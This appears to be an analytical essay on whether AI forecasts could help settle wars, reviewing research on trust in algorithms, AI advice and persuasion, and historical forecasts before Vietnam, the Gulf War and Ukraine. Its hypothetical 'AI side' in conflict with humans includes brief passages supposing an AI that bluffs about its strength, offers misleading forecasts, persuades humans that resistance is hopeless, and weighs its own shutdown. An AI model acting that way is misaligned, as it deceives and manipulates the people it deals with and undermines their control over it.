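*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used data such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. First, one group saw how 15 of the model's predictions compared with the students' actual results, a second group saw the same for 15 of their own predictions, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each of ten predictions within five percentiles of the student's true rank.

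People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and explain that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Even a very good forecaster would have this problem. One that is right 80% of the time has about a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in 15 forecasts.

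*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged 415 earlier guesses. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Further experiments on song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results, although other researchers had predicted algorithm aversion.

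The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake and could move part of the way towards its advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose one set of forecasts and reject the other. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared the algorithm with advice from other people, whereas most of the earlier studies compared it with the participant's own judgement. When Logg and colleagues had participants choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, the preference for the algorithm weakened. They point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had seen no results chose the algorithm more often than the human.

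A government deciding whether to believe a forecast of war would probably face conditions closer to those that produce algorithm aversion, because its leaders would have their own opinion and would have seen the forecaster make mistakes on other questions. Expertise may increase the aversion. Logg and colleagues found that 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 members of the public did, which made the professionals' answers less accurate.

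Whether partial acceptance is enough for peace depends on how much war would destroy. Suppose the human side puts the AI side's chance of winning at 0.2, and the AI side honestly reports an estimate of 0.6. If war would destroy a fifth of the disputed value, the two estimates must come within 25 percentage points of each other, so the human side has to close at least 15 points of the 40-point gap, or 37.5%. Participants in the photograph experiment moved that far on average when advice came from the algorithm, but not when it came from people. If war would destroy only a tenth of the value, the human side would have to close about 72% of the gap. Participants varied so widely, however, that these averages are a poor guide to what one leader would do.

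Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This could help governments accept a shared forecast, but each would be tempted to adjust it in its own favor. If both could move it by up to 10 percentage points, their estimates might end up 20 points apart. That would still allow a settlement if war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, but not if it would destroy only a tenth.

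### Reliance on AI in military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

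Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much, because they haven't yet learned its limits.

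These figures may exaggerate how easily an AI could change a leader's mind. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to trust their own judgement. Leaders, however, are often confident about their chances in a war.

In May 2025, Kahn and others gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, the cadets followed its advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had finished its training as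 for one that hadn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

This is encouraging because it suggests officers can learn to judge an AI by its testing. But West Point's training may not be the cause. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they knew more about AI to begin with.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. It comes from 516 cadet trials, which is close to the expected number of all easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9, or about 524).

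Participants in these experiments could check the AI's advice on the easier aircraft by comparing the picture with a guide, but leaders have no similar way to check an estimate of p. They would have to rely on the forecaster's record, and a good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed mistaken automated advice more often when the system had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy had varied. A forecaster that had been right for years might therefore face the least scrutiny when it predicted the outcome of a war.

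### Forecasting with a language model's help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell good AI advice from bad. In November 2023, 991 people answered six forecasting questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 prompted to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, prompted to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

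Errors were 24% smaller than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the bad one, and the difference between the two was not significant. But when the researchers asked each assistant the migration question directly, the good one's answer was 20% too high and the bad one's was 471% too high.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the result. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a significant difference. People may have ignored the bad assistant's worst numbers while learning something useful from the conversation. On the migration question, the group with the bad assistant did about as well as the control group, so the bad advice seems to have done little harm there. But the bad assistant's flaws were crude, and an AI trying to mislead people could offer a more plausible number.

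More recent work suggests that people give AI forecasts substantial weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares forecasting advice from a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert. In their final forecasts, participants gave the company's AI a weight of 0.65 and the other two 0.55 each, though the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. By the earlier calculation, these weights would allow a settlement if war would destroy a fifth of the value, but not if it would destroy a tenth.

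People can adjust how much they rely on an AI if they find out whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received this feedback relied more on helpful models than on unhelpful ones. Participants without feedback showed no significant sign of telling them apart. They also tended to trust the models from the start, and in one experiment they relied on the model's advice 83% of the time on the first trial. If a forecast of a war's outcome led to a settlement, the war would not be fought, and the human side would not find out whether the forecast was right.

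*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds that people who receive advice from an opaque AI tend to stay close to their first opinion, and that their response depends on their confidence and on whether the advice agrees with them. If two sides gave the same forecast equal weight, their disagreement would always shrink, but it can grow if each gives more weight to news it likes. Suppose the human side puts the AI side's chance of winning at 0.2, the AI side puts it at 0.6, and a neutral forecaster then puts it at 0.9. If the AI side moves 80% of the way towards the forecast and the human side moves 30%, they end up at 0.84 and 0.41, and the gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.43.

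In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants moved towards a language model's guess, though less when the guess was wrong. When it was wrong, they were more accurate if the model had also given them arguments for both possible answers. This suggests that a government could make people more critical of a forecast by also asking the forecaster for the best argument that each side would win.

Forecasting researchers also worry about what happens when everyone consults the same AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that averaging many people's forecasts works less well when their errors are correlated, and that AI could become a single source many people consult privately. Correlated errors would do less harm to bargaining, since two sides that share a mistake about p can still settle.

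### Persuasion

AI may also be able to persuade people through conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. AI moved it 4.6 points more.

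The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply. AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

Accuracy mattered much less. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false. This could make people more willing to accept a forecast while giving them less good reason to trust it. In the earlier single-offer example, an AI side that could convince the human side it was strong, whether or not it was, would always get the generous offer. There would be peace, but the human side's belief would no longer be evidence of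 the AI side's strength.

A rational human side would discount such claims because it knows its opponent has reason to bluff. It is less clear whether real people would. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although knowing that a message comes from an AI is different from knowing that it comes from an enemy.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. If a government accepted a settlement because an AI had persuaded it or its voters, support for the settlement might fade too. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies with a stranger, whereas a leader estimating p would have advisers to check the claims and probably a rival AI to argue the other side.

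### When the adviser is the opponent

In nearly all these experiments, the AI is a tool with no stake in what people decide. The aircraft adviser gains nothing when people answer wrongly, and neither does a forecasting assistant instructed to be overconfident. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to argue for a position, but the systems weren't competing with the listener for anything.

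The fundraising experiment comes closest to testing people whose interests conflict with the AI's. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI got people to give up more of their own money even though it was openly asking for it. But many people want to help a children's charity, and few would want to help an AI side that was threatening them.

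None of these experiments used an AI adversary, so they can't show whether people would believe an estimate of p from an AI that would gain from being believed. Casella and colleagues' mediation experiment did use opponents with conflicting interests, but they were all human, and the computer mediating between them was neutral.

A similar experiment could fill the gap. Participants would bargain over real money with an AI that had information about its own strength and gave them an estimate of it. The researchers would tell some participants that the AI earned more when they conceded more, and others that a neutral AI had made the same estimate. Comparing how far each group moved in response would show how much trust depends on the adviser's interests, though with much lower stakes than in a war.

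### Whether leaders should act on the forecast

Believing a forecast and acting on it are separate decisions. The just-war tradition, a body of ethical thought about when and how to fight, holds that nobody should go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, because a hopeless war ruins innocent people's lives for nothing. Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that AI is more likely to distort this judgement than improve it, even though an accurate estimate of p might seem to be just what a leader needs to make it.

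Renic accepts that humans have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. An AI free of those emotions might help them recognise wars they can't win. But he thinks it would concentrate on what it can measure, such as equipment and money, and neglect morale, will and luck. He compares this to the Vietnam War, in which American leaders relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics and underestimated their enemy's determination.

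A forecaster can give a useful probability without measuring every factor separately, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Luck and human will also affect elections and diplomatic negotiations, but tournaments can show whether forecasts of them are accurate. Humans also struggle to judge morale.

Renic's other objection would apply even to a perfect forecaster. The chance of success depends on what counts as success, which is a moral and political question. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. In Libya in 2011, NATO was certain to win militarily, and Renic thinks an AI would have confirmed this. But the country then disintegrated politically, which a forecast of military victory would not have covered.

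The same ambiguity could prevent a settlement between an AI side and a human side that believed the same forecasts. Suppose both accept that a war has a 30% chance of ending with the AI side shut down, a 10% chance of ending human self-government, and a 60% chance of leaving both sides intact. If each side counts its own survival as victory, the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70% and the human side puts its own at 90%. They agree on the probability of each outcome, but each expects too much from war. To bargain, they would need a forecast of how much each side would have left after each outcome.

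De Neufville argues in Telling the Future that a single probability doesn't help decision-makers much, because they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. (He works with a company that could sell such explanations.) Explanations would help leaders check whether a forecast answers the question they care about. But Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a long list of reasons can persuade people even when many of the reasons are false.

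The just-war test also gives an aggressor a reason to manipulate the forecast, because under the test a defender should not fight a hopeless war. Renic notes that many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. A Ukrainian government that believed them and applied the test strictly might have surrendered. An AI side that wanted humans to give in could try to convince them that resistance was hopeless, whether or not it was.

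## Historical cases: forecasts that leaders had before wars

Governments had detailed forecasts before the wars in Vietnam, the Persian Gulf and Ukraine, and all three wars happened anyway. These forecasts came from people rather than AI systems, but the optimistic claim requires any forecast to be accurate, reach both sides, convince them, and leave them willing to settle. The three cases failed on different requirements.

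### The Sigma games and Vietnam

In early 1964 the government of South Vietnam was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, thought the United States could stop them by threatening to bomb the North. Ford explains in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that Rostow expected the North's leaders to back down because they now had factories to lose.

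The Pentagon tested this idea in the Sigma war games, which it ran from 1962 to 1967. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a game on 6–9 April 1964 with three teams of about 15 players. According to the Hoover Institution panel transcript *To War or Not to War* (2024), one team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third China. Each team wrote down its moves, and a control group of experts decided what happened next.

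The American team bombed the North, and the North responded by sending more troops south. According to an official CIA history, this left the United States to either expand the war and risk Chinese intervention or back down and lose credibility. A second game in September had more senior players, including General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force; and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. It also ended in stalemate.

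The real war followed a similar course. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, North Vietnam sent more troops, and Saigon fell ten years later. In the September game, the player acting as president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before President Lyndon Johnson did. The players knew what the government was already considering, so this match is weaker evidence of foresight than the prediction that the North would answer bombing with more troops, which concerned the enemy's choice.

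LeMay angrily claimed that the April game was rigged, according to Ford, a CIA officer who was there. LeMay had some grounds for complaint. Jacquelyn Schneider, who moderated the Hoover panel, said that several players on the North Vietnamese team had commissioned or heard about research that described the Viet Cong as highly motivated. The game may have repeated what those players already believed. The historian Mark Moyar added that the games mostly tested gradually increasing pressure, while the Joint Chiefs wanted sudden, heavy bombing. The results were fairly good evidence against the policy Johnson adopted, but weaker evidence that no bombing campaign could work.

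The results reached people close to President Johnson, but it is unclear whether he saw them. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. But Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who led a related study, thought the president had probably read the findings.

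Other doubts didn't reach the president either. After the April game, the diplomat George Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was still considering air attacks that had proved ineffective in the game. Rusk apparently never answered. In October Ball sent senior officials a long memorandum that included a political settlement as an option, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* says formal discussion began only on 7 November, after the presidential election. On 19 November, Rusk, McNamara and Assistant Secretary of State William Bundy briefed Johnson on another review of the bombing plan but didn't mention that the review's intelligence officers expected bombing to fail.

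Johnson's officials also had forecasts that contradicted the games. An official intelligence estimate of 9 October judged that North Vietnam would probably suspend its attacks for a time if the United States gradually increased its bombing. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and correctly expected more attacks. Leaders who wanted to bomb could therefore cite the estimate. McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and LeMay dismissed the games as biased or useless.

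Some leaders may have believed the pessimistic forecasts and still chosen war. Moyar argues that Lyndon Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought abandoning South Vietnam would be worse, because he expected other Asian countries to then fall to communism. Robert Johnson similarly said that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative" because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead to an early communist takeover.

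A forecast of the chance of victory might not settle whether to fight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that saving South Vietnam is worth 100 units more to a president than losing it, and that fighting would use up 30 units. He should fight if the chance of success is above 30%. If he thinks losing South Vietnam would also mean losing its neighbours, the difference might be 200 units, and any chance above 15% would be enough. The forecast of what would follow a withdrawal therefore mattered as much as the forecast of the war. In June 1964 the CIA's board of analysts told the White House that the rest of the region, with the possible exception of Cambodia, would probably not fall quickly. The White House had asked for this assessment ten weeks after making the opposite view official policy.

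North Vietnam never saw the games, so they were not a shared forecast. But the American intelligence officers in the November review thought the North was already counting on a long war to wear down American resolve. If Moyar is right about Johnson, both sides expected a long war, although they may have disagreed about who would give up first. The games also failed to persuade important American officials, but the larger problem was that Hanoi wanted to unite Vietnam under communist rule and Washington would not accept a deal likely to allow it.

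Much of this evidence comes from the CIA, and Ford wrote the agency's official history, so he had an interest in showing that its analysts were right and policymakers ignored them. His account is more credible because it also includes the agency's failures, such as the October estimate.

### Casualty forecasts before the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States assembled a coalition to drive it out. Analysts inside and outside the government tried to estimate how many American soldiers would die or suffer wounds. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collected many of the results:

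| Forecaster | Date | US dead and wounded | US dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, according to press reports | September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 | not given separately |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | December 1990 | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Central Command medical staff | December 1990 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
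| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | not given | fewer than 1,000 |
| Army Personnel Command | February 1991 | 20,000 in the first five days of combat | not given |

Actual U.S. combat casualties were 147 dead and 357 wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties* (1991). Even the bottom of Epstein's range was about six times the total of 504, and the Central Command estimate was about 40 times it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) put deaths in the ground war at 79 Americans and an estimated 61 allies.

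Newspapers praised Mearsheimer, who had also predicted that the coalition would win in a week or less. The ground war took 100 hours, but he hadn't foreseen the long air campaign before it, and his upper limit of 1,000 deaths was nearly seven times the actual number. With so many forecasts covering such a wide range, one was likely to look good afterwards. The Dupuy Institute has a stake in the comparison because its founder, Trevor Dupuy, made one of the early forecasts.

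Some of the errors came from changes in the plan. The earliest official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack with a single army corps. Concern about casualties helped persuade President George H. W. Bush to approve a larger force and an attack around the Iraqi flank, so the high forecasts helped bring about the change that made them wrong. But the change of plan can't explain why the Army still expected 20,000 casualties in February, when the new plan was in place.

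Forecasters also expected the Iraqi army to fight harder. Epstein's defence was that "the Iraqis didn't resist." *The Perfect Enemy*, an article on the war, criticises well-known accounts of the American success for paying almost no attention to Iraqi morale. Morale was a hidden variable, like the relative effectiveness of the two armies in Lanchester's law, and it mattered more than the number of Iraqi soldiers.

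The official figures were also not meant to be best guesses. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, told the Senate that 20,000 was a worst-case estimate. His forces had prepared 18,000 hospital beds. Hospital planners have good reason to aim high, but leaders who are bargaining need the most likely figure. Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* finds that planners at the US Third Army also badly overestimated how long the war would last.

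The forecasts were much better about who would win. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that nearly all the scholars correctly predicted a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Vietnam or Korea. In the bargaining model's terms, the forecasts were right about p but wrong about the costs that make up d.

Less is known about what Iraq expected. According to the Iraqi transcript of a meeting a week before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. If he still believed this in the autumn, press reports that the Pentagon expected at least 20,000 casualties might have convinced him that Bush was bluffing. During the war, American officials kept their estimates secret because they feared losing public support. But they had gone to war even though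 they thought such losses were possible, so Saddam misjudged American resolve as well as military strength.

If both sides had believed a correct forecast, Saddam Hussein could not have hoped to deter an attack by threatening heavy casualties. Iraq's behavior during the war gives some reason to think he might then have withdrawn from Kuwait. In February 1991, after weeks of bombing, when Iraq knew much more about the coalition's strength, it offered to leave Kuwait on certain conditions and then accepted a Soviet plan for a withdrawal over three weeks.

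Agreement on the outcome still wasn't enough for a settlement. Bush rejected the Soviet plan and gave Iraq one week to leave. American officials had worried that a withdrawal would leave Iraq's army intact and able to threaten Kuwait again, which is a commitment problem. Saddam also had to consider his own survival, and a humiliating retreat might have looked more dangerous to him than a defeat he could present as heroic resistance. Schwarzkopf had expected Iraqis to overthrow Saddam quickly after the war, but by June 1991 he expected him to stay in power for the foreseeable future. Perfect forecasts of both the fighting and Iraqi politics would have shown that Iraq would lose Kuwait and that Saddam could survive the loss.

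The forecasts were wrong about the war's costs, and Iraq apparently didn't believe that the United States would accept the expected losses. A better forecast might have led Iraq to make an offer sooner, but the two sides would still have needed to agree on terms.

The casualty figures also depend on which deaths they include. *Comparative Mortality Among U.S. Military Personnel in the Persian Gulf Region* (Writer 1996) reports 372 American military deaths in the region between August 1990 and July 1991, of which only 147 were a direct result of combat. None of these figures includes Iraqi and Kuwaiti losses, which an estimate of d would have to cover.

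### Two kinds of forecast for Ukraine

American and British intelligence agencies detected Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine months in advance. In November 2021 CIA director William Burns went to Moscow and warned Russian leaders that an invasion would have serious consequences. The United States and Britain then shared their intelligence with allies and made some of it public. On 18 February 2022 President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv would be a target. Russia attacked six days later.

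Many governments had doubted the warnings. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, later said that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would take an enormous toll and that Russia had other options.

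The French correctly judged that Putin stood to lose a lot from the war, but they wrongly concluded that he would not start it. They had assumed, much as the bargaining model suggests, that he would see how much he stood to lose. Putin apparently expected a quick victory. Forecasting whether he would start the war therefore required knowing what he believed, whether or not it was true. American and British agencies had good evidence of his plans.

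US intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine but were much less accurate about its outcome. American news reports that February said General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Ukraine held the city, and Russian forces withdrew from the area around it by early April. General Scott Berrier, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. Satellites and intercepted messages could reveal preparations for an attack, but not how hard Ukrainians would resist.

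An earlier American intelligence failure made the warnings harder to believe. In 2003 the United States justified its invasion of Iraq by claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but no stockpiles were found. In February 2022 a reporter cited that failure when he pressed the State Department for evidence of an alleged Russian plot to fake an attack. His request was reasonable, but the 2003 failure was a poor guide to whether the evidence about Russian troops was accurate.

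The American government's interests had also changed since 2003, when it was arguing for a war it wanted to start. In 2022 it was trying to deter one. It could still gain from alarming its allies, who might then agree to tougher sanctions, but a false warning of an imminent invasion would have become obvious within weeks and further damaged its reputation. Ukraine's government had its own interest, which was to prevent panic. An audience that judged each warning only by the forecaster's past record would have missed these differences, a mistake much like algorithm aversion.

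Believing the warnings would have helped Ukraine prepare, but it wouldn't have given the two sides a shared estimate of who would win. American officials and Russian leaders both seem to have expected Russia to win quickly, and both were wrong. Showing Putin the American forecast of the outcome would probably have encouraged him.

Of the three cases, Ukraine best supports the view that better forecasting could prevent war, because Putin might not have invaded if he had known that Kyiv would hold and that the war would last for years. Forecasts that Russia would invade were accurate but weren't believed, and forecasts of the war's outcome were wrong. Putin might not have believed even an accurate forecast of the outcome, since he had good reason to treat an American prediction of Russian failure as a bluff. Making such a forecast would also have required measuring Ukraine's resolve, which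 even friendly governments misjudged.

### Forecasts that may have prevented wars

Studying only crises that ended in war makes forecasting look less useful than it is. Suppose leaders receive accurate forecasts in 40 crises and settle 30 of them as a result. A historian who studies only the other ten will find ten accurate forecasts that failed to prevent war and no successes. The 30 settlements may leave little evidence, because leaders who back down often claim that they never meant to fight. Statistical studies of past wars have a similar bias.

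In hindsight, people also give more attention to whichever forecast turned out to be right, as they did with Mearsheimer's. The Sigma games look impressive partly because people remember them better than the October 1964 estimate. To measure how good the forecasts were, a historian would have to collect all of them, including those for crises that ended peacefully.

The American decision not to intervene in Indochina in 1954 may be one of the missing successes. France was losing its war against Vietnamese communists, who had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favored American air strikes, but General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, opposed them. The Army estimated that air and naval power alone could not guarantee victory, and that winning would take seven American divisions if the French left and China stayed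 out. President Dwight Eisenhower did not send forces, and the garrison surrendered in May.

H. R. McMaster, a retired general and historian, said at the Hoover panel that Ridgway's report led to this restraint. The documents suggest only that the Army's estimate probably strengthened the case for staying out, and it may not have been decisive. Eisenhower had that estimate during the crisis, but Ridgway's more detailed survey of local conditions seems to have come after the garrison fell. Congressional leaders also refused to support intervention without allies, and Britain refused to join. The two sides didn't share the estimate, which informed one government's decision not to join a war that was already under way.

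Ten years later, a similar estimate of what a war would require did not have the same effect. In May 1964 McNamara told Johnson that any action against North Vietnam would have to allow for at least seven American divisions in Southeast Asia. By then the United States had thousands of military advisers in South Vietnam and had publicly committed itself to the country's survival, so withdrawing was harder than it had been in 1954.
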